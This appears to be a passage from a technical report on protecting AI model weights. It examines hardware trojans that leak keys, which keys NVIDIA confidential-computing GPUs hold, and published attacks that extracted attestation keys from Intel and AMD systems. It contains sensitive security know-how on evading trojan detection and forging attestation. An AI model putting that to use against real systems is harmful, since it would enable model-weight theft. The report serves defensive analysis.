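*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a test run from inside the package, in which a sensor on one die (a single piece of silicon) examines the electrical behaviour of a neighbouring die. The researchers tried this on an FPGA, using an AES trojan from a public benchmark collection that leaks the key through power consumption. They compared 500 traces from the altered circuit with 500 from a clean copy.

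Most customers have no known-clean chip to compare with. Companies that buy accelerators cannot inspect the design files or independently verify that a chip is clean. Comparing two chips of the same type does not reveal a trojan inserted during design, because both chips contain it.

Lin and colleagues described a test that needs no trusted chip. The tester averages many power traces with one key, changes a single bit of the key, averages again and looks at the difference. This would suit an owner of model weights, who can choose the storage key. The test works best against a simple trojan that is always active, and Lin's group designed one of their two trojans partly to resist it. It would also have missed the trojan in the masked PRESENT chips, which showed no leak in tens of millions of traces until someone triggered the trojan.

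Perez and Pagliarini think timing tests are unlikely to find their trojan, because it barely touches the paths that limit the chip's speed. Such tests would have had a good chance of catching the masked PRESENT prototype, because it lost a lot of speed.

### Looking at the silicon and the design

Imaging can reveal the altered circuit whether or not the trojan is active. A laboratory removes the chip's layers, photographs them with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the layout the designer sent to the factory. Perez and Pagliarini think this would probably reveal their trojan because of its size and the number of wires. In one of the PRESENT cores, the total length of signal wiring grew by about 43%. They add that imaging is slow and expensive and that the industry doesn't do it routinely.

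The most direct public test of using imaging to find trojans is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team made 40 small changes to the layouts of chips in four process generations, from 90 to 28 nanometres. Another team compared microscope images of the chips with the original design files and found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. This is a good result for defenders, but leading accelerators are far larger than these test chips and have much finer features.

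Trojans are much harder to find in larger chips. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, enough for about 20 billion simple gates. An addition the size of the one in the masked PRESENT chips would be about a billionth of that. A laboratory could concentrate on the parts of the chip that handle keys, but only if the designer identifies them, and a trojan might be connected to them from elsewhere.

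Imaging also destroys the chip. If the factory altered a mask, every chip made with that mask carries the change, and one sample is enough to reveal it. If the attacker altered only some batches, the laboratory could examine a clean chip while the compromised ones went to customers.

Changes to dopants are even harder to see. According to *CRESS*, scanning electron microscopy cannot detect them, but this is probably too strong, because the 2014 paper *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* reported a way to make them visible with microscopes. The method requires extra preparation, and an inspector has to be looking for such changes. Ghandali and colleagues similarly argue that even full reverse engineering would be unlikely to reveal a version of their trojan that only alters transistor parameters, but they did not build that version.

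Design verification happens earlier, on the files that describe the circuit. Software can track where secret data flows and flag a connection between a key and a part of the circuit that doesn't need it. Other tools look for wires whose signals almost never change, which may belong to a dormant trojan. These checks can help against a rogue engineer or a bad block from a supplier, but they can't detect a change made at the factory because it isn't in the files.

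The detectors' performance on large designs is also in doubt. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, note that public test circuits are much smaller than real chips, which can have millions of connections. They wrote software that inserts trojan-like patterns into large circuits without changing what the circuits do, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The patterns are harmless imitations, so the detectors weren't tested on a working key-leaking trojan, but the result suggests that good scores on the small public circuits are weak evidence of how well a detector will do on an accelerator.

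### Why a small payload is harder to notice

A trojan that steals weights has to keep a fast channel open for a long time, almost two hours for the largest model in the Wi-Fi experiment. Sending a key would take so little time that someone monitoring the radio would notice only if they were watching at that moment.

A trojan that leaks a key can also tolerate a worse signal than one that leaks weights. In the Wi-Fi experiment, a weaker but still ordinary connection gave the eavesdropper about seven wrong bits in every 10,000. These errors ruined every stolen model except the smallest version of LeNet-5. Restoring full accuracy for all of them took nine repetitions, or nearly 18 hours for the largest. At the same error rate, a 256-bit key would arrive without errors about 84% of the time.

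In the same experiment, a stronger hidden signal gave the eavesdropper fewer errors but eventually disturbed the legitimate receiver, making the trojan easier to detect. A trojan that leaks weights needs to transmit close to the strength that causes this disturbance to finish in a reasonable time, while one that leaks a key can use a much weaker signal and send the key repeatedly.

The defender can also average many measurements, which may reveal a faint signal. As Lin and colleagues put it in their slides, "More leakage makes detection easier for everyone". But the receiver knows what to look for and when, while a defender has to search through many possible patterns. Averaging also doesn't remove the differences between individual chips, which hide a small change in idle power.

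Even a trojan that leaks only a short message needs some hardware, however. Perez and Pagliarini's trojan grows with the length of the key, and they used 128-bit and 80-bit keys. For a 256-bit key, the same design would be larger and easier to find by imaging.

### Reaching the key and receiving the signal

The trojan must be physically connected to the key, which can be difficult in a chip with billions of transistors that the attacker may not understand. An attacker on the design team would know where to connect it, but an attacker at the factory would find this harder. *CRESS* rates even the dopant attack as requiring partial reverse engineering, because the factory must locate the target gates and work out what the neighbouring circuits do.

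Perez and Pagliarini think an attacker could identify an AES circuit by its repeating structure and then find the wires that carry the key. PRESENT would be harder to recognise. They also cite a later method for inserting trojans that needs only the layout. None of this shows how long the search would take in an accelerator, which may contain several AES circuits that handle different keys, only some of them useful to an attacker.

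A trojan also doesn't always need its own wire to the key, which weakens the objection. The dopant and masking trojans alter the encryption circuit, which already has the key, and the leak comes from the circuit's normal operation. The attack therefore needs many blocks to be processed under the same key, and loading stored weights easily meets that requirement. Loading a 3.6-terabyte model means decrypting about 225 billion 16-byte blocks, 9,000 times as many as the 25 million traces in the 90-nanometre experiment. However, an accelerator decrypts many blocks at once, and a receiver would have difficulty separating them.

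Someone also has to receive the signal, which is the more serious problem for the attacker. In the power experiments, the researchers had the chip on a test board in front of them. *CRESS* rates the complexity of the dopant attack as high partly because reading the leak needs specialised equipment. In a guarded data centre, the attacker would need an insider with access to the machine, or a device already hidden in its power supply or circuit board. The filters and converters that feed a modern accelerator would also smooth out much of a faint signal before it got far from the chip.

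An attacker may be able to receive a trojan's signal without physical access to the hardware. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attacks on cloud FPGAs in which another user's circuit measured power from inside the same chip, and a covert channel between GPUs in one server that used contention for shared cache memory. None of these attacks involved a trojan or stole an encryption key, but they show that software on shared hardware can sometimes pick up signals that would otherwise need physical access. An owner can remove most of that opportunity by giving each machine to a single trusted user.

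The objection is weakest when the owner has installed the model on a customer's premises and the customer is the thief, because the customer can measure the machine for months without breaking in. But someone with that much access may also be able to extract the keys by physical attack, without a trojan.

### What the experiments have not tested

Most published work on trojans in AI hardware concerns goals other than leaking keys or weights, such as HAMLOCK's tampering with a network's behaviour. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue that the trojan is undetectable because normal variation would mask its small overheads. That argument applies to power measurements but has little bearing on imaging.

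The key-leaking experiments used chips with one or a few encryption cores. Those in custom silicon were made in processes of 65 nanometres or older. The experiments recovered parts of keys, eight bits in one case and four in another. Repeating the process should recover the rest, but the signal might be much harder to separate from the noise of an accelerator running at full load. A useful experiment would place a leaking circuit in a large modern chip, run a real AI workload beside it, and measure how many bits a second reach a receiver outside the server.

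Researchers have tested detection even less. Those who built these trojans mostly assessed their stealth by argument or with their own measurements. Wu and colleagues could not run some standard verification tools because they weren't openly available. The imaging exercise with two opposing teams is a better model, since the searchers had to find changes that other people had made. Repeating it on an accelerator would be expensive and require the manufacturer's design files, which customers don't have.

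## Which keys a confidential-computing GPU holds

A trojan in an accelerator can leak only the keys that enter the accelerator. In the laboratory experiments, the altered circuit held the one key that mattered, but a data-centre GPU holds dozens of keys, most of which would not decrypt a model's weights. NVIDIA's published overviews of its confidential computing omit many details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, gives the fullest public account. It covers the H100, which is part of Hopper, NVIDIA's first GPU generation with confidential computing.

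### How the researchers mapped the keys

Several small security processors inside the GPU handle its keys. Outsiders cannot read their firmware, so Gu and colleagues studied the messages going in and out. NVIDIA publishes most of the source code for the driver, which controls the GPU from inside the confidential virtual machine, so the researchers added logging to that code and noted which processor received each message. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, is closed source, so they replaced libraries it calls, including the OpenSSL encryption library, with versions that recorded the calls. They then compared the behaviour with NVIDIA's patents, which are more detailed than its white papers but use broad legal language.

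The list of session keys is reliable because the driver must hold a copy of each one and its code is open. The account of which processor does what inside the GPU is partly inference. A 2023 conference talk assigned attestation to one processor, while NVIDIA's patents assign it to another. Gu and colleagues note that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But it would matter to someone placing a trojan or looking for one, who needs to know where the keys are.

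The method cannot find a secret that never leaves the chip, so an H100 may hold more keys than the study lists. Gu and colleagues also tested only one GPU per virtual machine, because their platform did not support confidential computing across multiple GPUs.

### Keys that prove the GPU is genuine

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent device identity key into each GPU's fuses, which are tiny elements that can be written only once. A certificate stored on the GPU authenticates the key, and further certificates link it to NVIDIA's root certificate.

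The GPU signs its attestation reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at start-up from a fused secret and measurements (cryptographic hashes) of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

Neither key decrypts data, but a thief could use either one to impersonate a GPU. With the identity key, the thief could certify their own attestation key and sign reports containing whatever measurements the verifier expects. The confidential virtual machine would then set up its session with the impostor and send it the weights. A stolen attestation key would allow the same fraud for a shorter time, because a GPU with updated firmware derives a new key and verifiers can stop accepting the old firmware. The identity key works for the life of the chip unless NVIDIA learns of the leak and revokes the key's certificate. Verifiers check for revocation online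 during attestation.

The impostor also needs a machine to which the owner would send weights, such as a server on a customer's premises, and that machine's CPU must pass its own attestation. A dishonest customer could realistically have such a machine, and researchers have already forged attestations with keys extracted from deployed hardware, as the next section describes.

An identity key can be easier to collect than a storage key, because the key of any H100 will work if the verifier accepts every genuine H100. An attacker whose trojan is in every H100 could then buy one and read the trojan's signal in a laboratory, without needing to receive a signal inside a guarded data centre. An owner can prevent this by accepting only GPUs on a list, since each identity certificate belongs to a single device.

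### Keys that protect traffic

When the GPU starts in confidential mode, the driver opens a session with it using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted channels. The driver and the GPU's system processor agree on a master secret, and both derive the session keys from it. Gu and colleagues found 44 session keys on the H100.

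| Key | Number | What it protects | What a leak would open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | 1 per GPU, permanent | Proof that the GPU is genuine | No data, but an impostor could pass attestation |
| Attestation key | 1 per set of measured firmware | Signatures on attestation reports | No data, but an impostor could pass until verifiers reject that firmware |
| Master secret | 1 per session | The 44 session keys | All protected traffic recorded in that session |
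| System-processor keys | 6 | Driver commands, small memory transfers, fault reports | Recorded commands and small transfers |
| Secure-processor keys | 6 | Launching work, wiping memory | Some recorded commands, and the means to forge new ones |
| Copy-engine keys | 32 | Bulk data, including weights, inputs and outputs | Whatever an attacker recorded passing through that engine in that direction |

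The six system-processor keys would be of little value to an attacker. Two protect commands and replies, two protect memory transfers (one for each direction), and two protect reports of memory faults. Gu and colleagues counted 4,394 memory transfers of this kind over the life of a virtual machine. If none was larger than 4,096 bytes, the largest size they timed, the total was at most 18 megabytes.

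Of the secure processor's six keys, three encrypt data and three sign commands. A leaked signing key can't decrypt anything, but an attacker who controls the host could use it to forge commands that the processor would accept. That would require an active attack on a running machine, which is much riskier for the attacker than decrypting a recording offline. One of the three encryption keys has no use yet. NVIDIA added it along with a new signing key for wiping memory, a job for which an older driver had reused another signing key. The total of 44 keys therefore depends on the driver version.

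The H100 uses eight copy engines to move bulk data between the CPU and the GPU. Each has four keys, one per direction for application software and one per direction for system software. The application keys for data entering the GPU would normally encrypt the weights. Gu and colleagues could only infer this, because CUDA, which does the copying, is closed-source.

Later measurements support the inference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. While 8.25 gibibytes of data travelled from the GPU to the CPU, the CPU's software made 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes. Bulk data therefore crosses under encryption, and the CPU holds a copy of the keys, so a trojan in either chip could leak them.

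If each key is 256 bits long, the eight keys that could protect incoming weights total 2,048 bits, which a trojan sending one bit a second would leak in 34 minutes. Leaking all 44 keys would take a little over three hours. Using separate keys limits the damage from a software bug that exposes one of them, but it barely slows a trojan, which could also leak the master secret and let its owner derive the other keys.

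### A recording of the weights being loaded

A session key decrypts only recorded traffic, but that traffic can include the whole model. When the CPU re-encrypts the weights under session keys and sends them to the GPU, anyone who records the transfer has a second encrypted copy of the weights, and the GPU holds the keys to it.

On current systems, the machine's operator can make such a recording without tapping a cable. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through a staging ("bounce") buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read. In the release notes for its confidential-computing software, NVIDIA (2025) acknowledges that an attacker with administrator access could quietly capture encrypted traffic and try to break it later.

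The second premise is therefore partly true of the GPU even when the CPU handles the storage key, but only if the thief controls the host.

However, the recording has to be complete, and a large model is spread across many GPUs. The assumed 3.6-terabyte model would need at least 45 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or six eight-GPU servers. Each GPU has its own session, so the attacker would need a trojan in every one and a way to receive signals from all of them. Eight keys from each of 45 GPUs come to about 92,000 bits, which is still a tiny amount of data, and the GPUs could all leak at once.

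Asad and Grunseid measured a loading rate of about 10 gigabytes a second into one B200, which would fill an H100's memory in eight seconds. The attacker has to record the loading while it happens, but someone who controls the host can restart the machine to repeat it. The trojan can leak the key at any time afterwards.

Changing session keys regularly would give little protection, because the trojan could keep the key that was in use when the weights arrived. In August 2025, NVIDIA did not support key rotation on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, or on groups of linked Hopper GPUs. To get new keys in linked groups, users had to shut down the virtual machine and start it again.

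### Old recordings and a stolen identity key

An attacker might record sessions for years and later steal the GPU's identity key. Whether that key could decrypt the recordings depends on how the two sides agree on the master secret.

SPDM offers two main ways to establish a session's secrets. The usual one is a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side picks a fresh random number, sends a value calculated from it, and combines its own number with the other side's value. Both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot calculate from the two values. The GPU's long-term key only signs the exchange to prove that the GPU took part. Someone who steals that key later can impersonate the GPU in future sessions but can't work out past secrets, a property known as forward secrecy. The other method starts from a secret the two sides already share, and a leak of that secret may expose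 earlier sessions.

The H100 almost certainly uses the first method. A newly created virtual machine shares no secret with whichever GPU the host attaches to it, and if it did, the certificates that Gu and colleagues describe would be unnecessary. A stolen identity key should therefore not decrypt previously recorded traffic. This protection requires both chips to generate unpredictable random numbers, and a trojan in either chip could make its numbers predictable.

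### The chip that handles the storage key

In the system that Gu and colleagues examined, the virtual machine on the CPU holds all sensitive data before it goes to the GPU. This is consistent with NVIDIA's key-release flow. None of the 44 session keys decrypts the stored file.

For an attacker who has already copied the encrypted file, the best place for a trojan is therefore the Intel or AMD CPU. The CPU also has an encryption engine between the processor and its memory, which uses a temporary key for each virtual machine. That key only hides the machine's memory from the host, whereas the storage key decrypts any copy of the file.

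A trojan in the key server's hardware could expose every model whose storage key the server unwraps, but an owner can buy the server from a different supplier and keep it in a different place. Some GPU boards carry a small security chip from another manufacturer, Microchip, which checks the first piece of GPU firmware at start-up. Gu and colleagues do not mention the chip taking part in the key negotiation.

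Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe systems whose accelerators have no confidential computing of their own. Only the CPU's protected area is allowed to use the accelerator, and it sends the weights there unencrypted. A trojan in such an accelerator would have no useful key to leak, but anyone who could tap the connection could read the weights directly.

An owner could change which keys the GPU holds through software alone. A virtual machine can pass the storage key to the GPU and have the GPU decrypt the file, which an owner might do to load the weights faster. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core's worth of encryption ran at a time for each GPU, which limited how fast data could be loaded. A later section examines proposals to decrypt the weights only inside the accelerator, which would put the storage key there by design.

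### Why an altered chip passes attestation

An H100's attestation report has 64 measurement records, which contain hashes of components such as firmware and configuration settings. The verifier compares them with a list of correct values that it downloads from NVIDIA.

A circuit added at the factory changes none of this. The firmware is the same, so its hashes match and it passes secure boot, which refuses to run firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. The identity key is genuine, because NVIDIA fused it into the altered chip as it would into any other. No record describes the chip's circuits, and it is hard to see how one could, since the circuit doing the measuring would be part of the same chip.

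Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that hardware vendors provide ways to detect whether anyone meaningfully modified the hardware during shipping. This is reasonable for a swapped board or replaced firmware, which would fail the identity or measurement checks. The claim does not cover alterations made before shipping, and a device soldered on beside the GPU would not change the GPU's measurements.

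Attestation has some value after someone discovers a trojan, because each GPU has its own certificate. NVIDIA could revoke the certificates of the affected chips, and key servers that check for revocation would stop sending keys to those chips. If the trojan were in the design, however, NVIDIA would have to revoke the certificates of every chip of that type.

The blind spot follows from the published threat model, which treats the GPU's silicon as trustworthy. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the host's operating system, firmware and memory, and who can intercept traffic between the CPU and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware or unplug the GPU. They exclude attacks that only make the system unavailable, and sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. All the threats they include come from outside the GPU.

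Pattern Labs and Anthropic list tampered hardware as a risk and group it with the flaws that confidential computing introduces. They recommend patching promptly and, for the most sensitive models, having a team look for undiscovered flaws. Patches change software and firmware, so they can't remove a trojan circuit, though new firmware might stop using the part of the chip that contains it.

### What the host can observe

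An attacker who controls the host may also be able to receive the trojan's signal without special equipment. Gu and colleagues found several small leaks of information from the H100 to the host, even in confidential mode. The host can read command headers and queue positions, although the contents of commands are encrypted. Large memory transfers take measurably longer than small ones. Some signals that report a finished task are also unprotected.

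Gu and colleagues also read all 16 megabytes of the address space through which the host normally controls the GPU. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the locations returned zero because a hardware firewall hides them. Another 1,042 locations (0.02%) still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and asked why these locations need to be readable.

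They considered these leaks as ways for a host to learn about an honest GPU's work. A trojan could turn such a leak into a covert channel if it could influence what the host observes. Nobody seems to have measured how fast such a channel would be, but a key has very few bits. This makes the third premise easier to satisfy for a dishonest customer or cloud operator, but not for a thief who doesn't control the host.

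Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the exposed fields and making transfers take constant time, which would close the original leaks and also narrow these paths.

### Blackwell and the links between GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. On Hopper, NVLink traffic was unencrypted even when a group of GPUs served one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA left it unencrypted for speed, according to Gu and colleagues. Blackwell adds encryption hardware to the links, as a contributor to the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* explains.

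In August 2025 NVIDIA's software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. By June 2026 Asad and Grunseid could test eight B200s with encrypted links. Confidential mode slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, and slowed training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%.

Encrypted links between GPUs add to the keys that each GPU holds. Gu and colleagues expected each pair of GPUs to need its own keys, and a server of eight GPUs has 28 pairs. Leaking these keys would normally expose less than leaking the copy-engine keys. During inference, each GPU keeps its share of the weights in its own memory, and the links mostly carry intermediate results. An attacker could learn users' data from those results, but they would offer only an indirect way to steal the model.

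Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights always stay encrypted, including in GPU memory. Tinfoil (2026), another company in the field, says the compute cores and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) both handle unencrypted data.

NVIDIA's release notes suggest that whether a GPU encrypts its external memory depends on the product. According to the notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but the B200 entry contains no such statement. The difference makes sense, because the B200's memory is inside the chip package, where it is hard to probe, while the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are on the circuit board. Asad and Grunseid's list of what confidential mode encrypts includes the connections to the CPU and the links between GPUs but not memory, though they did not audit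 security. Tinfoil is therefore probably right about the B200, whose hardware protects memory by blocking outside access.

Encrypted memory would not stop a trojan in the GPU itself, because the GPU has to decrypt the weights to use them. It would help against a trojan in the memory chips, which come from other suppliers. On a B200, such a trojan could read the weights but would hold none of the GPU's keys, so it would still have to smuggle out terabytes of data. On an RTX PRO 6000, the weights in the memory chips should be unreadable, though a trojan in the GPU might leak the memory key to someone who had recorded the memory traffic.

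### Direct access to the CPU's memory

The staging buffer makes recording easy, and the industry is working to remove it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are adopting a set of standards often called Trusted I/O. Under these standards, the virtual machine checks the GPU once and then lets it read and write private memory directly over a hardware-encrypted connection. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Trusted I/O was not yet in use when Gu and colleagues finished revising their study. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted connection and device checks in February 2026. The B200 that Asad and Grunseid tested still used staging buffers.

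Trusted I/O would make recording harder, since the encrypted weights would no longer sit in memory that the host can read, and an attacker would have to tap the physical connection. But it would also give the GPU access to the memory where the virtual machine keeps its secrets, possibly including the storage key. The CPU would still limit which memory the GPU can reach, but if the permitted area included the storage key, a trojan in the GPU could read the one key it cannot reach today. Owners who adopt Trusted I/O should keep the storage key outside that area and erase it as soon as the weights are loaded.

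### Rubin, AMD and Google

NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends confidential computing from one server to a rack of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. If each pair of GPUs still needed its own key, the rack would need 2,556 keys. The same page credits the extension partly to NVLink-C2C, the direct chip-to-chip connection NVIDIA uses to join its own CPUs to its GPUs. In a rack with NVIDIA's CPUs, one company would supply both the chip that handles the storage key and the chip that handles the session keys, so an attacker inside NVIDIA could reach either.

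No outside study of AMD's accelerators or Google's TPUs seems to list their keys the way Gu and colleagues did for NVIDIA's H100. That study depended on NVIDIA having published most of its driver code, so an owner who wants the same information about another accelerator would probably have to get it from the manufacturer.

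## Keys extracted from deployed confidential-computing systems

Researchers have extracted keys from deployed confidential-computing products using cheap equipment or firmware flaws. These attacks didn't involve trojans, but they show what a thief can do with a few hundred stolen bits. Most of the keys came from CPUs, which matters for model weights because NVIDIA's key-release flow sends the storage key to a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

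### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on server CPUs (The Hacker News, 2025). It works against both Intel forms of confidential computing: SGX, which protects part of a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. It also works, with a narrower result, against SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX.

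In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and lets an observer record the encrypted data passing between memory and CPU. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the machine's operator already has. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives the attack time as three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes.

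The attack works because the CPU's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value in the same place always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can't decrypt the data but can recognise repeats, which can be enough to reveal a secret that a program handles in small pieces, each with only a few possible values. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by observing a single signature. Intel's earlier SGX design for PCs had stronger memory encryption but covered only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the stronger protection so that the server version could cover up to a terabyte.

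The stolen key, called the provisioning certification key, certifies the attestation key that signs an Intel CPU's reports, as the identity key does in an H100. Chuang and colleagues attacked a fully updated machine, which Intel's attestation system gave its highest status, "UpToDate". With the machine's key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. According to the Ritual engineer, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest status.

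Researchers recovered signing keys from a program running in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips, despite Ciphertext Hiding, a feature that stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The leak is serious, but these keys don't let an attacker forge attestation reports for the chip.

### Borrowed GPU reports

Chuang and colleagues didn't extract a secret from an NVIDIA GPU, although press accounts listed NVIDIA among the companies whose protections TEE.fail defeats. They took an attestation report from a genuine NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as if the GPU were their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running a notebook server and a chat interface for a language model without any hardware protection. Both applications used dstack, Phala Network's kit for running software inside TDX.

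The trick works because the GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, but doesn't tie it to a particular virtual machine. Software in the virtual machine makes that connection, and the verifier trusts the software because of the CPU's report. If a thief can forge the CPU's report, the verifier can no longer rely on the connection. The random number the verifier sends at the start doesn't help much, because it shows only that a report is fresh, and a thief could pass the number on to a GPU elsewhere and get a fresh report back.

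The consequences for model weights could be worse than in the demonstration. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's key-release design, a thief who forges the report also chooses the public key used to encrypt the storage key when it is sent back, so they can read the storage key. If the thief is a customer who already has the encrypted weights on local disks, they could then decrypt them. Chuang and colleagues didn't try this on model weights, but the abilities they demonstrated would be enough if the key server accepts any genuine Intel CPU.

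The second premise of the trojan argument is therefore too narrow. The chip doesn't have to handle a key that decrypts the weights, because a thief can use a key that lets them pass attestation to get the decryption key.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two similar attacks on older servers became public a few weeks before TEE.fail.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
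| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key extracted, SGX reports forged |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | SGX provisioning key extracted, AMD SEV-SNP attestation bypassed |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | TDX and SGX provisioning key extracted, reports forged, signing keys taken from a program under SEV-SNP |

WireTap came from the team behind TEE.fail. It only reads memory traffic, whereas Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also tampers with it, according to Intel's comparison of the two. The WireTap researchers obtained their key in under 45 minutes and tested forged reports against four blockchain networks. One was the test network of Secret, a blockchain for private contracts, and it sent them the seed that protects its data.

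Battering RAM is the cheapest of the three and the most discouraging for anyone relying on patches. Intel and AMD had already updated their firmware against BadRAM, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. According to the team's conference abstract, reproduced by CySecStream (2026), those updates check the memory when the machine starts, but Battering RAM changes its behaviour later.

TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory type in current servers. Before that, an owner could have responded to the DDR4 results by buying newer machines.

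### Root secrets in the fuses

The memory attacks extracted keys that chips had derived from other secrets. Researchers have also tried to extract the root secrets, which manufacturers burn into a chip's fuses.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the 256-bit root seed of AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of server chips with SEV-SNP. They needed only software and the powers an untrusted operator is assumed to have, including control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware.

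AMD designed its attestation keys to survive a firmware flaw. The chip repeatedly hashes the root seed to derive a different key for each firmware version. Because nobody can reverse the hashing, someone who steals the key of an old version can't calculate the key of a newer one, and verifiers can refuse old versions. With the root seed, Shen and Qin could calculate the keys for all versions, including those AMD has yet to release, and forge reports for any of them.

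AMD learned of the attack in April 2026 and replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack first requires another exploit, which relies on a flaw already disclosed in 2021. This reply is unconvincing because AMD can't repair the older flaw in chips it has already sold. Its remedy was to give updated firmware keys that an attacker couldn't calculate, which works only if the root seed stays secret. The flaw doesn't affect AMD's two newer generations in the same way, so the published attack is limited to Milan. An earlier team had extracted the same kind of seed from AMD chips by disturbing their voltage, but this required opening the server.

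The other case concerns small Intel processors for cheap computers. In August 2024, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted two of the root keys behind SGX, as Intel (2024) acknowledged. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* pointed out that he had the keys only in encrypted form, and that they were useless without a 128-bit "global wrapping key" embedded in the processor. On 31 March 2026 he announced that he had extracted the wrapping key from an Intel Gemini Lake chip.

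If both claims are correct, an encrypted copy that was useless for 19 months became readable once a 128-bit key leaked. An attacker could likewise keep a stolen copy of encrypted weights until its key leaked. According to CyberMaterial, the researcher says that all chips of the same microarchitecture share the wrapping key, so it could decrypt root keys copied from any Gemini Lake chip.

Intel (2026) treats the extraction as a claim and notes that the researcher had physical access to machines without Intel's current protections. The affected products are Pentium and Celeron processors, which are unsuitable for running leading models, and TDX isn't affected. The case therefore doesn't threaten AI data centres, though it shows the risk of sharing one key across a whole product line.

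### One key, accepted everywhere

One stolen attestation secret can be very useful to an attacker because verifiers usually check that a machine is genuine without checking which machine it is.

Intel's provisioning key belongs to a single CPU, but a key server that accepts every genuine Intel CPU will accept that CPU wherever it is. Flashbots, an Ethereum research company, notes that an attestation report certifies the processor's model, microcode version and software at launch, but not the processor's location. The Ritual engineer gives the example of Google's confidential virtual machines. Google publishes their firmware, and a TDX report doesn't tie the machine to a Google building, so the engineer could run the same firmware on a server in a basement and get a report that looked like one from a Google data centre.

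As with an H100's identity key, an attacker can therefore buy a server and extract its key at home, possibly long before the fraud. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod worried that someone could take the key from a CPU months or years before a company buys the CPU second-hand. The thief could then impersonate the new owner's machine, even though that machine is genuine and undamaged.

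| Stolen secret | What one copy gives a thief |
|---|---|
| An H100 session key, for comparison | Recorded traffic in one direction through part of one GPU, from one session |
| Provisioning key of an Intel server CPU | Forged reports that work from any computer, wherever the verifier accepts that CPU |
| Root seed of an AMD Milan CPU | Forged reports for that CPU at every firmware version |
| Wrapping key of Intel's Gemini Lake | The root keys of any chip of that type, if the thief has the encrypted versions |
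| Master key of the Secret network | Private contract data of the whole network |

A thief who has session keys also needs a recording of the weights being loaded. With one Intel provisioning key, the thief could get the storage key without a recording, and could reuse the provisioning key on every other model whose owner accepts that CPU until someone noticed and revoked the key.

Flashbots writes that these attacks "do not require high-bandwidth data exfiltration", since a few secret bits are enough to undermine the whole trust model. It was discussing blockchain servers that people run themselves, but the same reasoning applies to a trojan with a very slow covert channel.

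An older example more closely resembles the theft of encrypted weights. Everyone who buys an Ultra HD Blu-ray disc has an encrypted copy of the film. PowerDVD, a PC program that plays these discs, used SGX to protect the keys that decrypt them. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers extracted attestation keys from one outdated PC and used them to obtain the disc keys, which would let anyone play the films. PowerDVD accepted outdated machines because its maker didn't want to require customers to install firmware updates. TEE.fail achieved a similar result on a fully updated machine.

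The owner's design can also make one key especially valuable. All nodes in the Secret network share its master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from one node's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key. They did not need to forge an attestation report, so better attestation alone would not have prevented the theft.

### How the vendors responded

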